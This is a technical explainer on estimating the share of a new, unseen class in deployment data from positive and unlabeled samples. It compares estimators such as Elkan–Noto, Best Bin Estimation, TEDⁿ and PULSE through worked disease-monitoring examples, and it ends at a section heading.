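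Some problems have a unique answer even though they meet neither sufficient condition. Garg and colleagues give an example with four inputs and two known classes, where only one of the six possible pairs of inputs leads to valid shares. If the list of inputs is finite, trying every combination will show whether the answer is unique, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. The search also relies on weak positivity, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

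### Why more data may not help quickly

Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to the true ν as both samples grow, for any known class and any irreducible new one. An analyst cannot use the theorem to work out how many cases are needed, and no general theorem could provide that number.

A certain laboratory finding might appear in one in a million patients with a known disease and never in patients with a new disease that otherwise looks identical. That finding alone makes the new disease irreducible, but with 10,000 training records and 10,000 deployment records, there is about a 98% chance that no record contains it. Samples from a hospital where nobody has the new disease and one where every patient has it would then be indistinguishable, so any estimator must be badly wrong for at least one of the hospitals.

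With enough records the finding would eventually appear, which is why the estimator converges. But for any sample size, a finding could be too rare to show up. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, every estimator's worst-case average error stays above a fixed constant at any sample size. For the same reason, no informative upper confidence limit on ν holds for all distributions. Such limits can exist when the number of possible inputs is finite, but they still depend on irreducibility.

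Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a rate by adding an assumption about the distributions. With an anchor region, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million makes this quantity about eight times smaller. But the rare laboratory finding is itself an anchor region, so the rate is of little use until the samples are large enough to contain some of those cases.

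*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train a classifier without estimating the class prior, but its theory still relies on the assumption that some inputs are certain to be positive.

### Estimating the share without irreducibility

The condition sometimes fails for reasons an analyst can foresee. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the example of radiation detectors that look for caesium-137. Laboratories can measure the caesium spectrum, but background radiation usually covers all the energies that caesium emits and more, so no energy is unique to the known source. A marketing team has a similar problem when it estimates how many people will buy a product, since no customer profile makes a purchase certain.

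An invented example makes it easier to compare the proposed remedies. One known disease makes up 80% of deployment cases and a new one 20%:

| Symptoms | Known disease | New disease | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and rash | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Fever only | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Rash only | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Neither | 10% | 30% | 14% |

The smallest ratio is 60/70, so the known disease's share can be at most 85.7%. The standard estimate of ν is therefore 14.3%, which is too low because some patients with the new disease also have both symptoms.

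Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) propose regrouping in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, and later presented the method in *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. In the theoretical version, the analyst moves the new cases that most resemble the known class into that class. In this example, those are the new patients with both fever and rash, who make up 4% of the deployment data. The enlarged known class then has an anchor region, because no remaining new patient has both symptoms. The estimate of ν becomes 16%, closer to the true 20% but still too low.

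Nobody can carry out this version directly, because it requires knowing which cases are new. In practice, Yao and colleagues take the deployment cases that look most typical of the known class and add them to its labelled sample. Zhu and colleagues report that the implementation moves 10% of the deployment cases. With 1,000 cases in each sample, 100 patients with both symptoms would join the 700 already in the labelled sample. The proportion with both symptoms in that sample would rise from 70% to 72.7%, and the estimate of ν to 17.5%. Moving 200 patients would give exactly 20%, while moving all 600 would give 26.2%. The right number depends on how much the new disease resembles the known one, which the analyst doesn't know.

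Regrouping can also make a correct estimate wrong. If no new patient had both symptoms, the standard estimate would be right, and moving 100 patients would raise it from 20% to 23%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the practical version always lowers the estimated share of the known class, whether or not it was too high, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on ν.

Zhu and colleagues' own method requires some knowledge about the deployment cases. They show that the true known share equals s × q_max, where s is the highest probability, across all inputs, that a case belongs to the known class. Irreducibility is the special case s = 1. In the example, 56 of every 60 patients with both symptoms have the known disease, so s is 56/60, or 93.3%. Multiplying this by the q_max of 85.7% gives the correct share, 80%.

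Their algorithm is more general. It needs an upper limit on the probability that a case with given symptoms belongs to a known class, and the limit must be exact for at least some of the inputs that matter. The algorithm keeps each deployment case with a probability equal to that limit, applies a standard method to the cases it keeps, and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. Setting the limit too high does no harm, but setting it too low is dangerous. With 97% instead of 93.3%, the estimate of ν would be 16.9%, still better than 14.3%, while 85% would give 27.1%.

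Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) object in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* that this knowledge is usually unavailable. A hospital may be able to get it by testing patients, though. If a laboratory tested 300 randomly chosen deployment patients with fever and rash, it would find the known disease in about 280 of them. If the other figures are exact, the hospital could then estimate ν to within about 2.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The tests go beyond the original problem, which has no deployment labels, but the hospital needs them only for patients who look most typical of the known disease.

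Zhu and colleagues applied four existing methods to ten test problems where irreducibility fails, and compared each method's original, regrouped and subsampled versions. Subsampling had the smallest average error in 37 of the 40 comparisons, while regrouping was worse than the unmodified method in 22. On the gamma-ray data, one method had an average error of 0.045 unmodified, 0.117 with regrouping and 0.013 with subsampling. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because only subsampling received the additional information, and most of the tests used data constructed to suit subsampling's assumptions. The results are good evidence that correct outside knowledge helps, but they provide little evidence about what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

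Other approaches replace irreducibility with an assumption about the shape of the distributions. Liu and colleagues use a density-ratio model that allows the new class to overlap with known ones. Hirose and colleagues assume that two features are independent within a class. In the example, fever and rash are independent among patients with the new disease, since 50% have fever, 40% have a rash and 20% have both. The analyst can try different shares for the known disease, subtract its patients each time, and check whether the two symptoms are independent among those who remain. This gives a quadratic equation for the known disease's share, with solutions 80% and 140%. Only 80% is possible, so ν is 20%, even though irreducibility fails.

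This assumption can also be wrong. If the new class contains two diseases, fever and rash may be independent within each disease but not in the combined group. Irreducibility is very hard to check without examples of the new class, but Hirose and colleagues have developed tests of independence that use only the samples available for estimating the share. Two yes-or-no symptoms are not enough for such a test, because the analyst has already chosen the share that makes them look independent. The test needs more detailed features, such as the patient's temperature and the extent of the rash.

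## Estimating the new-class share with one known class

With one known class, estimating ν means finding inputs that this class produces and the new class does not, then comparing how often they occur in training and in deployment. This was easy with four symptom patterns, because a table could list every ratio. The same X-ray image almost never occurs twice, so practitioners train a classifier that turns each input into a score, then compare the scores in training and deployment.

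### A classifier that separates training data from deployment data

*A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) describes a method that uses a separate classifier. The analyst labels every training example of the known class 1 and every deployment case 0, trains any classifier that outputs probabilities, and applies a one-dimensional method to its scores. The classifier already in use is unsuitable because it was trained to tell the known classes from each other. Many of the deployment cases labelled 0 also belong to the known class, and the procedure relies on the new classifier being unable to tell them from the training examples.

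If the two samples are the same size, the ideal score for an input x is

g(x) = f_1(x) / [f_1(x) + p_deploy(x)],

which rearranges to p_deploy(x)/f_1(x) = (1 − g(x))/g(x). The smallest value of this ratio, which is the largest share the known class can have, occurs where the score is highest. Inputs with the same score also have the same ratio, so replacing each input by its score loses nothing that matters for the share. Lin and Long prove that the smallest new-class share compatible with the ideal scores equals the smallest one compatible with the full inputs.

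Suppose one known disease makes up 80% of deployment cases and a new one 20%, and that the scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Known disease | New disease | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0% | 32% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Low | 20% | 70% | 30% |

The analyst can measure the first and last columns but not the middle one. With samples of equal size, the ideal scores for the three bands are 55.6%, 51.3% and 40%. Even a patient who certainly has the known disease scores only 55.6%, because the deployment data contain 80 such patients for every 100 in the training data, so the score is not the probability of having the known disease. The analyst can still use that 55.6% to calculate the known disease's share of the deployment data, which is (1 − 0.556)/0.556, or 0.8.

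Real classifiers only approximate the ideal score, but *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an imperfect classifier can be good enough to estimate the new-class share. In its toy example, known cases are spread evenly over one triangle and new cases over a lopsided triangle below it. A horizontal line would separate the two, but a linear classifier trained to tell known cases from deployment data draws a slanted one. Although the classifier ranks many cases in the wrong order, it still gives its highest scores only to known cases, which is all the estimate requires.

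A bad classifier still gives a valid but looser limit on the known share, because any fixed scoring rule gives known cases the same distribution of scores in deployment as in training.

This argument applies only to cases the classifier was not trained on. A large neural network can memorise which sample each case came from. If it scored every training example 1 and every deployment case 0, the two samples would seem not to overlap, and ν would appear to be 100%. The analyst therefore sets aside part of each sample before training and uses only those cases for the estimate.

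### The Elkan–Noto estimator

The simplest way to use the scores is to average them. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, consider a data set in which some known cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. If every known case has the same probability c of being labelled, a classifier trained to predict which cases are labelled gives g(x) = c × P(known | x). Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the scores of held-out labelled cases, then divide the number of labelled cases by c to get the total number of known cases.

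Pooling 1,000 training examples with 1,000 deployment cases gives a data set of this kind. If c is 55.6%, the pool contains 1,000/0.556, or 1,800, known cases. A thousand of them are the training examples, so 800 of the 1,000 deployment cases are known and ν is 20%.

The average score equals c only if P(known | x) is 1 for every labelled case. Elkan and Noto's proof sets it to 1 on the grounds that a labelled case is known. But another case with the same input might be new, so the step is valid only if the two classes never produce the same inputs. In the example they do, in the middle and low bands. The average score of the known patients is

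0.4 × 55.6% + 0.4 × 51.3% + 0.2 × 40% = 50.7%,

which implies 1,971 known cases in the pool, 971 of them in deployment. The estimate of ν is 2.9% instead of 20%, although the classifier is ideal and there is no sampling error.

Elkan and Noto also consider using the highest score instead of the average. This method needs only an anchor region, and in the example it gives 55.6% and the correct answer. They still recommend the average, because the highest score depends on a single case and varies a lot from sample to sample. Averaging can work well when the classes barely overlap. In their simulation, where the true c was 20%, averaging over 20 held-out labelled cases gave an estimate of 19.3%.

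They also state that the share cannot be identified when the labelled and unlabelled cases come from separate samples, as they do in monitoring. Without further assumptions, it cannot be identified from a single sample either, because the data determine only the product of c and P(known | x). Assuming that the classes don't overlap makes the share identifiable in both situations, which is why the pooled calculation works.

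An older approach that matches distributions has the same weakness. It looks for the multiple of the known class's distribution closest to the whole deployment distribution. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) states that this tends to overestimate the known share when classes overlap. Du Plessis and colleagues address this by heavily penalizing any share that would require more known cases in some region than the total number of cases there.

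### The slope at the right end of the ROC curve

The highest score is too noisy and the average is biased, so later methods compare the fractions of cases above a threshold. For a threshold z, let K(z) be the fraction of known cases that score at least z, and let D(z) and N(z) be the same fractions for deployment cases and new cases. Since the known class makes up a share q = 1 − ν of the deployment data,

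D(z) = q K(z) + ν N(z).

If no new-class case reaches the threshold z, D(z)/K(z) exactly equals the known-class share q. In the high band, 40% of known-class cases and 32% of deployment cases reach the threshold, so q is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8 and the new-class share ν is 0.2.

The ratio D(z)/K(z) can be read from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a classifier's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Here a detection is a deployment case that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a known training example that scores below it. The ratio is the slope of the line from a point on the curve to the curve's right end, where the threshold is so high that both rates are 100%. In the example, the point for the high band has a false alarm rate of 60% and a detection rate of 68%, so the slope is 32/40. For an ideal classifier, the slope of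 the curve itself at the right end is the largest share the known class can have.

Very few cases have scores that high, so the ROC curve is ragged at the end, where the slope is needed. Sanderson and Scott therefore fit a smooth curve to the whole ROC curve and take the fitted curve's slope at that end. They chose this over the estimator of Blanchard and colleagues, whose confidence limits hold for any distribution but are too conservative to be useful in practice. Fitting a curve uses more of the data but assumes that the ROC curve has a particular shape.

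Sanderson and Scott also derived upper confidence limits for the class shares from the fitted curves. With 3,738 training and 1,849 test cases, the limit was typically 0.03 from the true share. With 140 training and 41 test cases, it was typically 0.54 away, too far to be useful.

Scott's later method takes the smallest slope between the right end and any point on the curve, after raising D(z) and lowering K(z) to allow for sampling error. Lin and Long point out that statisticians had met this problem before in multiple testing, where they estimate how many of a large number of hypotheses are true. One of Lin and Long's estimators sets a single threshold near the top and raises it as the sample grows, slowly enough that plenty of known cases remain above it. They prove that the estimate converges to the smallest admissible ν if the classifier converges to the ideal one.

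### Kernel, tree and density-ratio estimators

Other methods search for the same region of nearly pure known cases in different ways. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari's 2016 kernel method works directly on the inputs, representing each sample by the average of its kernel features. It then subtracts more and more of the known class's average from the deployment average until the remainder no longer looks like the average of any set of cases. Garg and colleagues call it the first computationally feasible algorithm with a proof that it converges to the true share. Yao and colleagues note that this guarantee requires a stronger version of irreducibility.

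The method works poorly when inputs have thousands of dimensions, because distances between raw images are only weakly related to what the images show. It is also slow on large data sets. Garg and colleagues had to compress each image to 50 numbers before applying the version known as KM2. On photographs of cats and dogs, with a true share of 0.5, KM2's average error was 0.331, and the largest possible error was 0.5.

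Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, use a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly on one feature at a time. Their method, TIcE, pools the two samples as in the Elkan–Noto calculation. Apart from chance variation, the fraction of labelled cases in any subset of the pool is at most c, and it equals c if every case in the subset belongs to the known class. TIcE grows a tree on one part of the data to find subsets with many labelled cases, then measures the labelled fraction of those subsets in the other part. It subtracts a margin for sampling error from each fraction and takes the highest result as its estimate of c.

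Each of these limits on c holds with a chosen probability, but the highest of many limits does not hold with that same probability. Bekker and Davis accept this because they want a close estimate rather than a guaranteed limit. The margin can still be large. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the example's high band contains 7,200 cases. Even if all of them were available for measurement, the margin would lower the estimate of c from 55.6% to 51.9%, and the estimate of ν would be about 7%. In Bekker and Davis's experiments on 11 data sets, the average error was 0.09 with the recommended setting.

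TIcE is about ten times faster than its competitors and suits records with a modest number of informative fields. It is less suited to images, because a single pixel gives almost no information about whether a photograph shows a cat, and the tree therefore has difficulty finding a pure subset. TIcE's error on images of cats and dogs was 0.286.

Ivanov's *DEDPUL* (2019) avoids that difficulty by starting from a classifier's scores. It estimates the density of the scores in each sample, takes the ratio of the two densities, and then alternately updates the share and each case's probability of being known. The classifier handles the high dimension, but the method's theory requires an ideal classifier or one that ranks cases in the same order. According to Garg and colleagues, Ivanov concedes that the method often fails and returns a known share of zero, which would make every case new. It must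 then use a different estimator.

The density ratio can also be restricted in advance. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) builds it from a separate component for each feature. Its simulations use only five features and 250 to 1,250 unlabelled cases, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on images.

### Best Bin Estimation

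Garg and colleagues' own method, Best Bin Estimation, compares the fractions above a threshold and chooses the threshold from the data. The analyst

1. splits both samples and trains a classifier on one part to tell known examples from deployment cases;
2. scores the held-out part, which contains n_K known examples and n_D deployment cases;
3. computes K(z) and D(z) for every threshold z;
4. finds the threshold ẑ with the smallest value of

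   D(z)/K(z) + [(1 + γ)/K(z)] × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n_D)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_K))];

5. reports D(ẑ)/K(ẑ) as the known share and one minus that as ν.

The second term in step 4 is an allowance for sampling error. It comes from a standard inequality that bounds the gap between the observed and true fractions at all thresholds at once, except with probability δ. Because the allowance is divided by K(z), it becomes very large when few known examples pass the threshold. The small constant γ is included for the proof, because without it the method might in an extreme case choose a threshold that hardly any known examples reach. Garg and colleagues set γ to 0.01 and found no significant difference when they set it to zero.

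The allowance affects only the choice of threshold, and the reported share is the ratio without it. Scott's method includes the allowance in the ratio it reports, so it tends to underestimate ν.

Here is the calculation for the example, with δ = 0.1 and the observed fractions equal to the true ones:

| Cases above the threshold | K | D | D/K | With allowance, 1,000 of each | With allowance, 10,000 of each |
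|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 40% | 32% | 0.800 | 1.017 | 0.869 |
| High and middle bands | 80% | 70% | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.087 | 1.027 |

With 10,000 held-out cases in each sample, the method selects the high band and correctly estimates ν as 20%. With 1,000, it selects the larger group, which includes some new cases, and the estimate falls to 12.5%. The selection switches at about 2,100 cases. A hospital that ran the method every month on a growing sample could therefore see its estimate of ν jump by more than half without any change in its patients.

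### The error bound

Let z* be the threshold at which the true ratio D/K is smallest, and write

E = [√(log(4/δ)/n_D) + √(log(4/δ)/n_K)] / K(z*).

Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate ν̂ satisfies

ν − ν N(z*)/K(z*) − c₂E ≤ ν̂ ≤ ν + c₁E,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. As the samples grow, E shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample size. The term ν N(z*)/K(z*) stays, unless some threshold excludes every new case while a fixed fraction of known cases still passes. Garg and colleagues call this the pure positive bin property. It amounts to an anchor region in the classifier's scores.

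The proof requires many more held-out cases when the pure bin contains a smaller fraction of the known cases. For δ = 0.1, each sample must have at least 46 held-out cases if the bin contains 40% of known cases, but about 74,000 if it contains only 1%.

The theorem establishes how fast the error shrinks, but nobody should use it to calculate an interval. With γ = 0.01, the constant c₁ in the proof is so large that, in the example, ten million cases in each sample would still leave an upper limit above 100%. An inequality used in the proof is much more practical. It says that at every threshold, the observed ratio differs from the true one by at most

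[√(log(4/δ)/(2n_D)) + (true ratio) × √(log(4/δ)/(2n_K))] / K(z),

with K(z) taken from the held-out data. For the high band with 10,000 cases in each sample, the true ratio is then at most 0.863, so ν is at least 13.7% with 90% confidence, provided the known class has not changed. The analyst may pick the threshold after seeing the data.

### Two errors in opposite directions

New cases above the threshold make the estimate of ν too low. Dividing the mixture equation by K(z) shows by how much:

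1 − D(z)/K(z) = ν × [1 − N(z)/K(z)].

If 5% of new patients scored in the high band, the band would contain 33% of deployment cases instead of 32%. The ratio would rise to 0.825 and the estimate of ν would fall to 0.175. With the looser threshold, which 80% of known and 30% of new patients pass, the estimate is 0.125. The size of the underestimate depends on how often new cases pass compared with known ones. A threshold that 5% of new cases pass lowers the estimate by an eighth of ν when 40% of known cases pass it, but by half of ν when only 10% do.

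Searching for the smallest ratio has the opposite effect, because it tends to select thresholds where chance has made the ratio too small. Suppose only 1% of known patients and no new patients reach a threshold. With 1,000 held-out cases in each sample, about ten known examples and eight deployment cases would pass. Even if exactly ten known examples passed, there would be about a 31% chance that six or fewer deployment cases did. Six would give a ratio of 0.6 and an estimate of 40% for ν, twice the true figure.

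The search can fail completely if it makes no allowance for sampling error. When the highest-scoring held-out case is a training example, a threshold just below its score has one known example above it and no deployment cases. The ratio is then zero, and the estimate of ν is 100%. Assuming equal samples and no tied scores, this would happen about 56% of the time in the example, and half the time if there were no new disease. Garg and colleagues report that minimising the plain ratio also gave poor estimates in their experiments.

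*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses Best Bin Estimation to estimate how common a condition is, but its short summary of the method gives the smallest ratio without the allowance. Implementers should work from the original algorithm or at least require a minimum number of known examples above the threshold.

With the allowance in place, a little of this upward error remains, because the method still selects the ratio for being small. In small samples, the allowance also favours larger, less pure groups, which lowers the estimate of ν. The two errors may partly cancel, but an analyst can't count on it. A plot of the ratio against the threshold can help. If the ratio levels off while hundreds of known examples are still above the threshold, that is consistent with a pure bin. If it keeps falling until no cases remain above the threshold,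 that suggests new cases are present even at the highest scores. A level stretch doesn't prove purity, because new cases that look exactly like known ones also produce one.

### Results from 2021

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on labelled data with the labels hidden. They split each data set into a known class and a new one, each making up half of the unlabelled data. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated share, which is the same for q and ν. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object, and the handwritten digits come from MNIST.

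| Known class and new class | TEDⁿ | Best Bin | DEDPUL | Elkan–Noto | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five kinds of object and the other five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Photographs, cats and dogs | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Digits 0–7 and 3–9 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.099 |

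TEDⁿ, short for Transform-Estimate-Discard, alternates between Best Bin Estimation and training. After each estimate, it removes the deployment cases that look most like known ones, matching the number removed to the estimated share of known cases, and trains the classifier for another round on the rest. Otherwise, large networks gradually memorise the known cases in the deployment data and learn to give them low scores, which makes the pure bin deteriorate.

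The Best Bin column makes the method look better than it would in deployment, because Garg and colleagues stopped training at the point where the classifier did best on data with true labels, which nobody monitoring a deployed system has. They did the same for DEDPUL and Elkan–Noto. TEDⁿ used no such labels and still had the smallest error in every row. Stopping when the loss on held-out unlabelled data no longer improved needs no extra labels, but it ended training too early. One network's accuracy on the photographs fell from 78.3% to 60.4%, and the share estimates also got worse.

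Given the same classifier, Best Bin Estimation and DEDPUL were about equally accurate, so the reasons to prefer Best Bin Estimation are mainly its guarantee and its simplicity. In a separate run, it was more accurate than Scott's method, with errors of 0.072 versus 0.091 on the ten kinds of object and 0.028 versus 0.063 on digits 0–4 and 5–9.

In the last row of the table, the classes overlap because both contain the digits 3 to 7. Only the known class contains the digits 0, 1 and 2, so an anchor region still exists. The Elkan–Noto error is the largest in that row and more than twice its error on digits 0–4 and 5–9, as expected from a method that assumes no overlap.

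The classifier's quality affected the error more than the choice among the better estimators did. When Garg and colleagues replaced the image network with a plain fully connected one on the ten kinds of object, the error of TEDⁿ rose from 0.026 to 0.225. Best Bin Estimation had an error of 0.177 and DEDPUL 0.138. On film reviews, where they fine-tuned the language model BERT, TEDⁿ and Best Bin Estimation had errors of about 0.01 or less. Small samples also increased the error. On a concrete data set with only 81 held-out unlabelled cases, the errors were 0.071 for TEDⁿ and 0.152 for Best Bin Estimation.

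These results are less informative about monitoring than they seem, because a new class usually starts out small. The shortfall from an impure bin shrinks with ν, but sampling error does not. An error of 0.03 hardly matters when half the cases are new, but it is larger than the whole new class when ν is 2%. Garg and colleagues varied the share, but for the photographs and film reviews they left out high known shares because every method gave trivial estimates there. A monitoring team is most likely to face those high shares. The tables also give absolute errors, so they don't show whether a method tends to underestimate or overestimate the new class's share.

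The methods are still in use, but later benchmarks have focused on classification. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare 17 algorithms for classifying individual cases, in what they describe as the first systematic benchmark for PU learning. They do not cover estimating the share and refer readers to existing estimators, including the kernel method and Best Bin Estimation.

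Their work does identify a problem for anyone updating the 2021 figures. Many PU experiments create the labelled sample by taking known cases out of the unlabelled data, which lowers the share of known cases in the remainder. If half of all cases are known and the experimenter removes a fifth of those, 44.4% of the remaining cases are known. A perfect estimator scored against the original 50% would appear to have an error of 0.056, which is larger than TEDⁿ's error in four of the five rows above.

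## Estimating all shares when there are several known classes

With several known classes, we can still use the one-class methods by taking one class at a time. To estimate the share of disease A, treat A as the only known class and group the B patients with the new ones as "everyone else". For any known class j, the deployment distribution is

p_deploy(x) = q_j f_j(x) + (1 − q_j) rest_j(x),

where rest_j(x) is the distribution of inputs among all cases outside class j. This is a PU problem in which q_j is the share of the known class. Solving it for each of the k known classes gives q_1 … q_k, and one minus their sum gives ν.

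Sanderson and Scott prove that this gives the true shares of all k+1 classes as the samples grow, provided that for each known class j, no mixture of the other classes, including the new one, contains a portion of class j. This is the irreducibility condition again, with all the other classes in place of the new class. If the condition fails for some class, its estimate converges to a share that is too high. The new class's share is estimated as one minus the sum of the known classes' shares, so with unlimited data it is either correct or too low.

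### Small errors add up

Suppose there are ten known classes and the method overestimates each share by 0.01. Each estimate is close, but their sum is too high by 0.10, so a new class with a true share of 0.20 appears to have only 0.10. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error in the new class's share ν would be about 0.03.

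In practice they tend to go the same way, because outsiders above Best Bin Estimation's threshold raise the estimate, as Garg and colleagues showed for a single known class. Let K_j be the fraction of class j cases that pass the threshold for class j, and R_j the fraction of all other deployment cases that pass it. Apart from sampling error, the estimated share is

q_j + (1 − q_j) × R_j/K_j,

and the second term is never negative. Suppose each of ten known diseases accounts for 8% of patients, and each threshold lets through 40% of the patients with its own disease and 0.4% of everyone else. Each estimated share is then 8.9%, and ν appears to be 10.8% instead of 20%. With a hundred known diseases at 0.8% each and equally good thresholds, the estimated shares would add up to 179%.

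Having more classes also makes the thresholds worse, because each class has fewer training examples and the allowance for sampling error then favours loose thresholds. Suppose a class makes up 0.8% of the deployment data, with 100 held-out examples and 10,000 deployment cases. A strict threshold that 40% of the class and no other cases pass would give the right share, while a loose one that 90% of the class and 4% of other cases pass would give 5.2%. With the usual settings, the method computes 0.385 for the strict threshold and 0.220 for the loose one, and picks the loose one because its value is lower. Eighty-five estimates like this would add up to more than 400%.

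Something similar happened when Garg and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. They treated 85 kinds as known and solved a separate problem for each. The absolute errors in the known shares added up to 6.31. Since the true known shares added up to only 0.70, the estimates must have added up to at least 5.6. This total was already above 1, so the new class was given an estimated share of zero, although its true share was 0.298.

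When every class is known, the estimated shares should add up to one, so a wrong total is easy to spot and correct. Sanderson and Scott tested a version of their method for this case, which fits all the classes together and forces the shares to add up to one. On data sets with three or more classes, its average error was 0.114, versus 0.143 for the version that allows for a new class. When a new class is possible, any total below one is plausible for the known classes, and there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to the new class and how much to estimation error.

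Confidence limits have the same problem. Sanderson and Scott calculate a lower limit for each class by subtracting the upper limits of all the others from one. If there are ten known classes and each upper limit is 0.03 above the true share, the lower limit for ν is 0.30 below the true value, so it would be negative for a new class with a 20% share. Also, if each of the ten upper limits holds with 95% probability, they are only guaranteed to all hold together with 50% probability.

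### Why pooling the known classes fails

Combining all the training data into one "known" class leaves a single PU problem, so errors from separate estimates don't add up. This works only if the known classes occur in the same proportions relative to each other in deployment as in training. Otherwise, the pooled training data are not a representative sample of the known part of the deployment data.

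Consider the earlier example with four symptom patterns, where only A patients show pattern 1 and only B patients show pattern 2. A makes up 50% of the deployment data, B 30% and the new disease 20%. If the training data are half A and half B, the percentages are:

| Symptom pattern | Training data | Deployment data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30% | 32% | 1.07 |
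| 4 | 25% | 33% | 1.32 |

The smallest ratio is 0.60, so the pooled class appears to make up at most 60% of the deployment data, and the estimate of ν is 40%. Because B has become rarer relative to A, the method counts the surplus A patients as new.

When every known class has an anchor region, this error is always an overestimate of ν. The ratio in the anchor region of class j is q_j/t_j, where t_j is the share of class j in the training data. Pooling uses the smallest of these ratios to estimate 1 − ν. Their average, weighted by t_j, is 1 − ν, so the smallest is too low unless all the ratios are equal. If one known disease disappeared altogether, its ratio would be zero and every patient would appear to belong to the new class.

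An estimator biased in the other direction can hide this bias. The Elkan–Noto estimator, which underestimates ν when classes overlap, gives 3.6% for the same pooled data with ideal scores. The true figure, 20%, lies between the two estimates, so the two errors might cancel on another data set.

### How PULSE estimates the shares

Garg and colleagues' solution is to correct the proportions of the training data before pooling them. Their method is called PULSE, short for Positive and Unlabeled learning post Label Shift Estimation. It relies on the fact that

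p_deploy(x) = (1 − ν) p_known(x) + ν f_new(x),

where p_known is the mixture of known classes in their deployment proportions, q_j/(1 − ν). Anyone who had a sample from p_known would face only one PU problem, however many known classes there were. PULSE constructs an approximate sample as follows:

1. Split the training data and the deployment data, setting aside part of each.
2. Train an ordinary k-way classifier on the labelled examples that remain for training.
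3. For each known class j, use the classifier's probability for that class as a score. Apply Best Bin Estimation to the held-out examples of class j and the held-out deployment cases. This gives a rough share for each class.
4. Divide the rough shares by their total, so that they add up to one.
5. Resample both parts of the training data to match these proportions.
6. Train a second classifier to tell the resampled training data from the deployment data, and solve the single PU problem for ν. PULSE does this with the alternating procedure of TEDⁿ.
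7. Multiply the proportions from step 4 by 1 − ν to get the known shares.

In the running example, suppose step 3 gives 0.52 for A and 0.32 for B, each 0.02 too high. Subtracting their sum from one would give 0.16 for ν. Dividing each estimate by their sum, 0.84, gives 0.619 and 0.381, close to the true proportions among the known cases, 0.625 and 0.375. If the training data contain 1,000 patients, half with each disease, step 5 resamples them to about 619 with A and 381 with B. The second classifier is then used to look for patients the resampled data cannot account for.

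Standard label-shift estimators cannot replace step 3. Garg and colleagues point out that this would be circular, because the estimators first need to know which deployment cases belong to known classes. Using the k-way classifier also avoids training a separate model for each class. But that classifier has only learned to tell the known classes from each other, so nothing in its training discourages it from giving a new patient a high score for B. The method relies on the highest scores for each class going almost entirely to members of that class. Garg and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and found it approximately true for small enough groups of high scorers.

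### What normalising can and cannot correct

Dividing by the total removes the error if every rough share is too high by the same percentage. If the shares are instead too high by the same absolute amount, they remain too similar after normalising. In the example with loose thresholds, a class with a true share of 0.8% was estimated at 5.2%. Another class, twice as common and with equally loose thresholds, would be estimated at 6.0%, so after normalising it would appear only 15% more common than the first.

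Errors in these proportions also affect ν, because the training data after resampling still differ slightly from the known part of the deployment data. Garg and colleagues give a bound that includes this effect. Let P be the fraction of known deployment cases above the second classifier's best threshold, and P̂ the fraction expected in the resampled training data. The mismatch can change the estimate of ν by up to

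(1 − ν) × |P − P̂| / P̂.

Suppose only B patients exceed this threshold. Then P and P̂ are proportional to B's true and estimated shares of the known cases, 0.375 and 0.381, and the formula gives 1.25 percentage points. With unlimited data and an ideal second classifier, PULSE would estimate ν at about 21.3%, much better than the 16% from subtraction.

A lopsided error does more harm. Suppose some new patients get very high scores for B, so step 3 gives 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. Normalising turns these into 0.556 and 0.444, which makes B much too common in the resampled data. If the second classifier again isolates a group of pure B patients, the estimate of ν is 32.5%. Simple subtraction would give 10%, which is slightly closer to the true 20%. The subtraction estimate is too low, as expected, whereas PULSE can be wrong in either direction. An analyst can calculate the subtraction estimate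 directly from the step 3 shares. If it is well above zero in a large sample, it provides evidence of a new class without relying on the later steps.

### How the error bound grows with the number of classes

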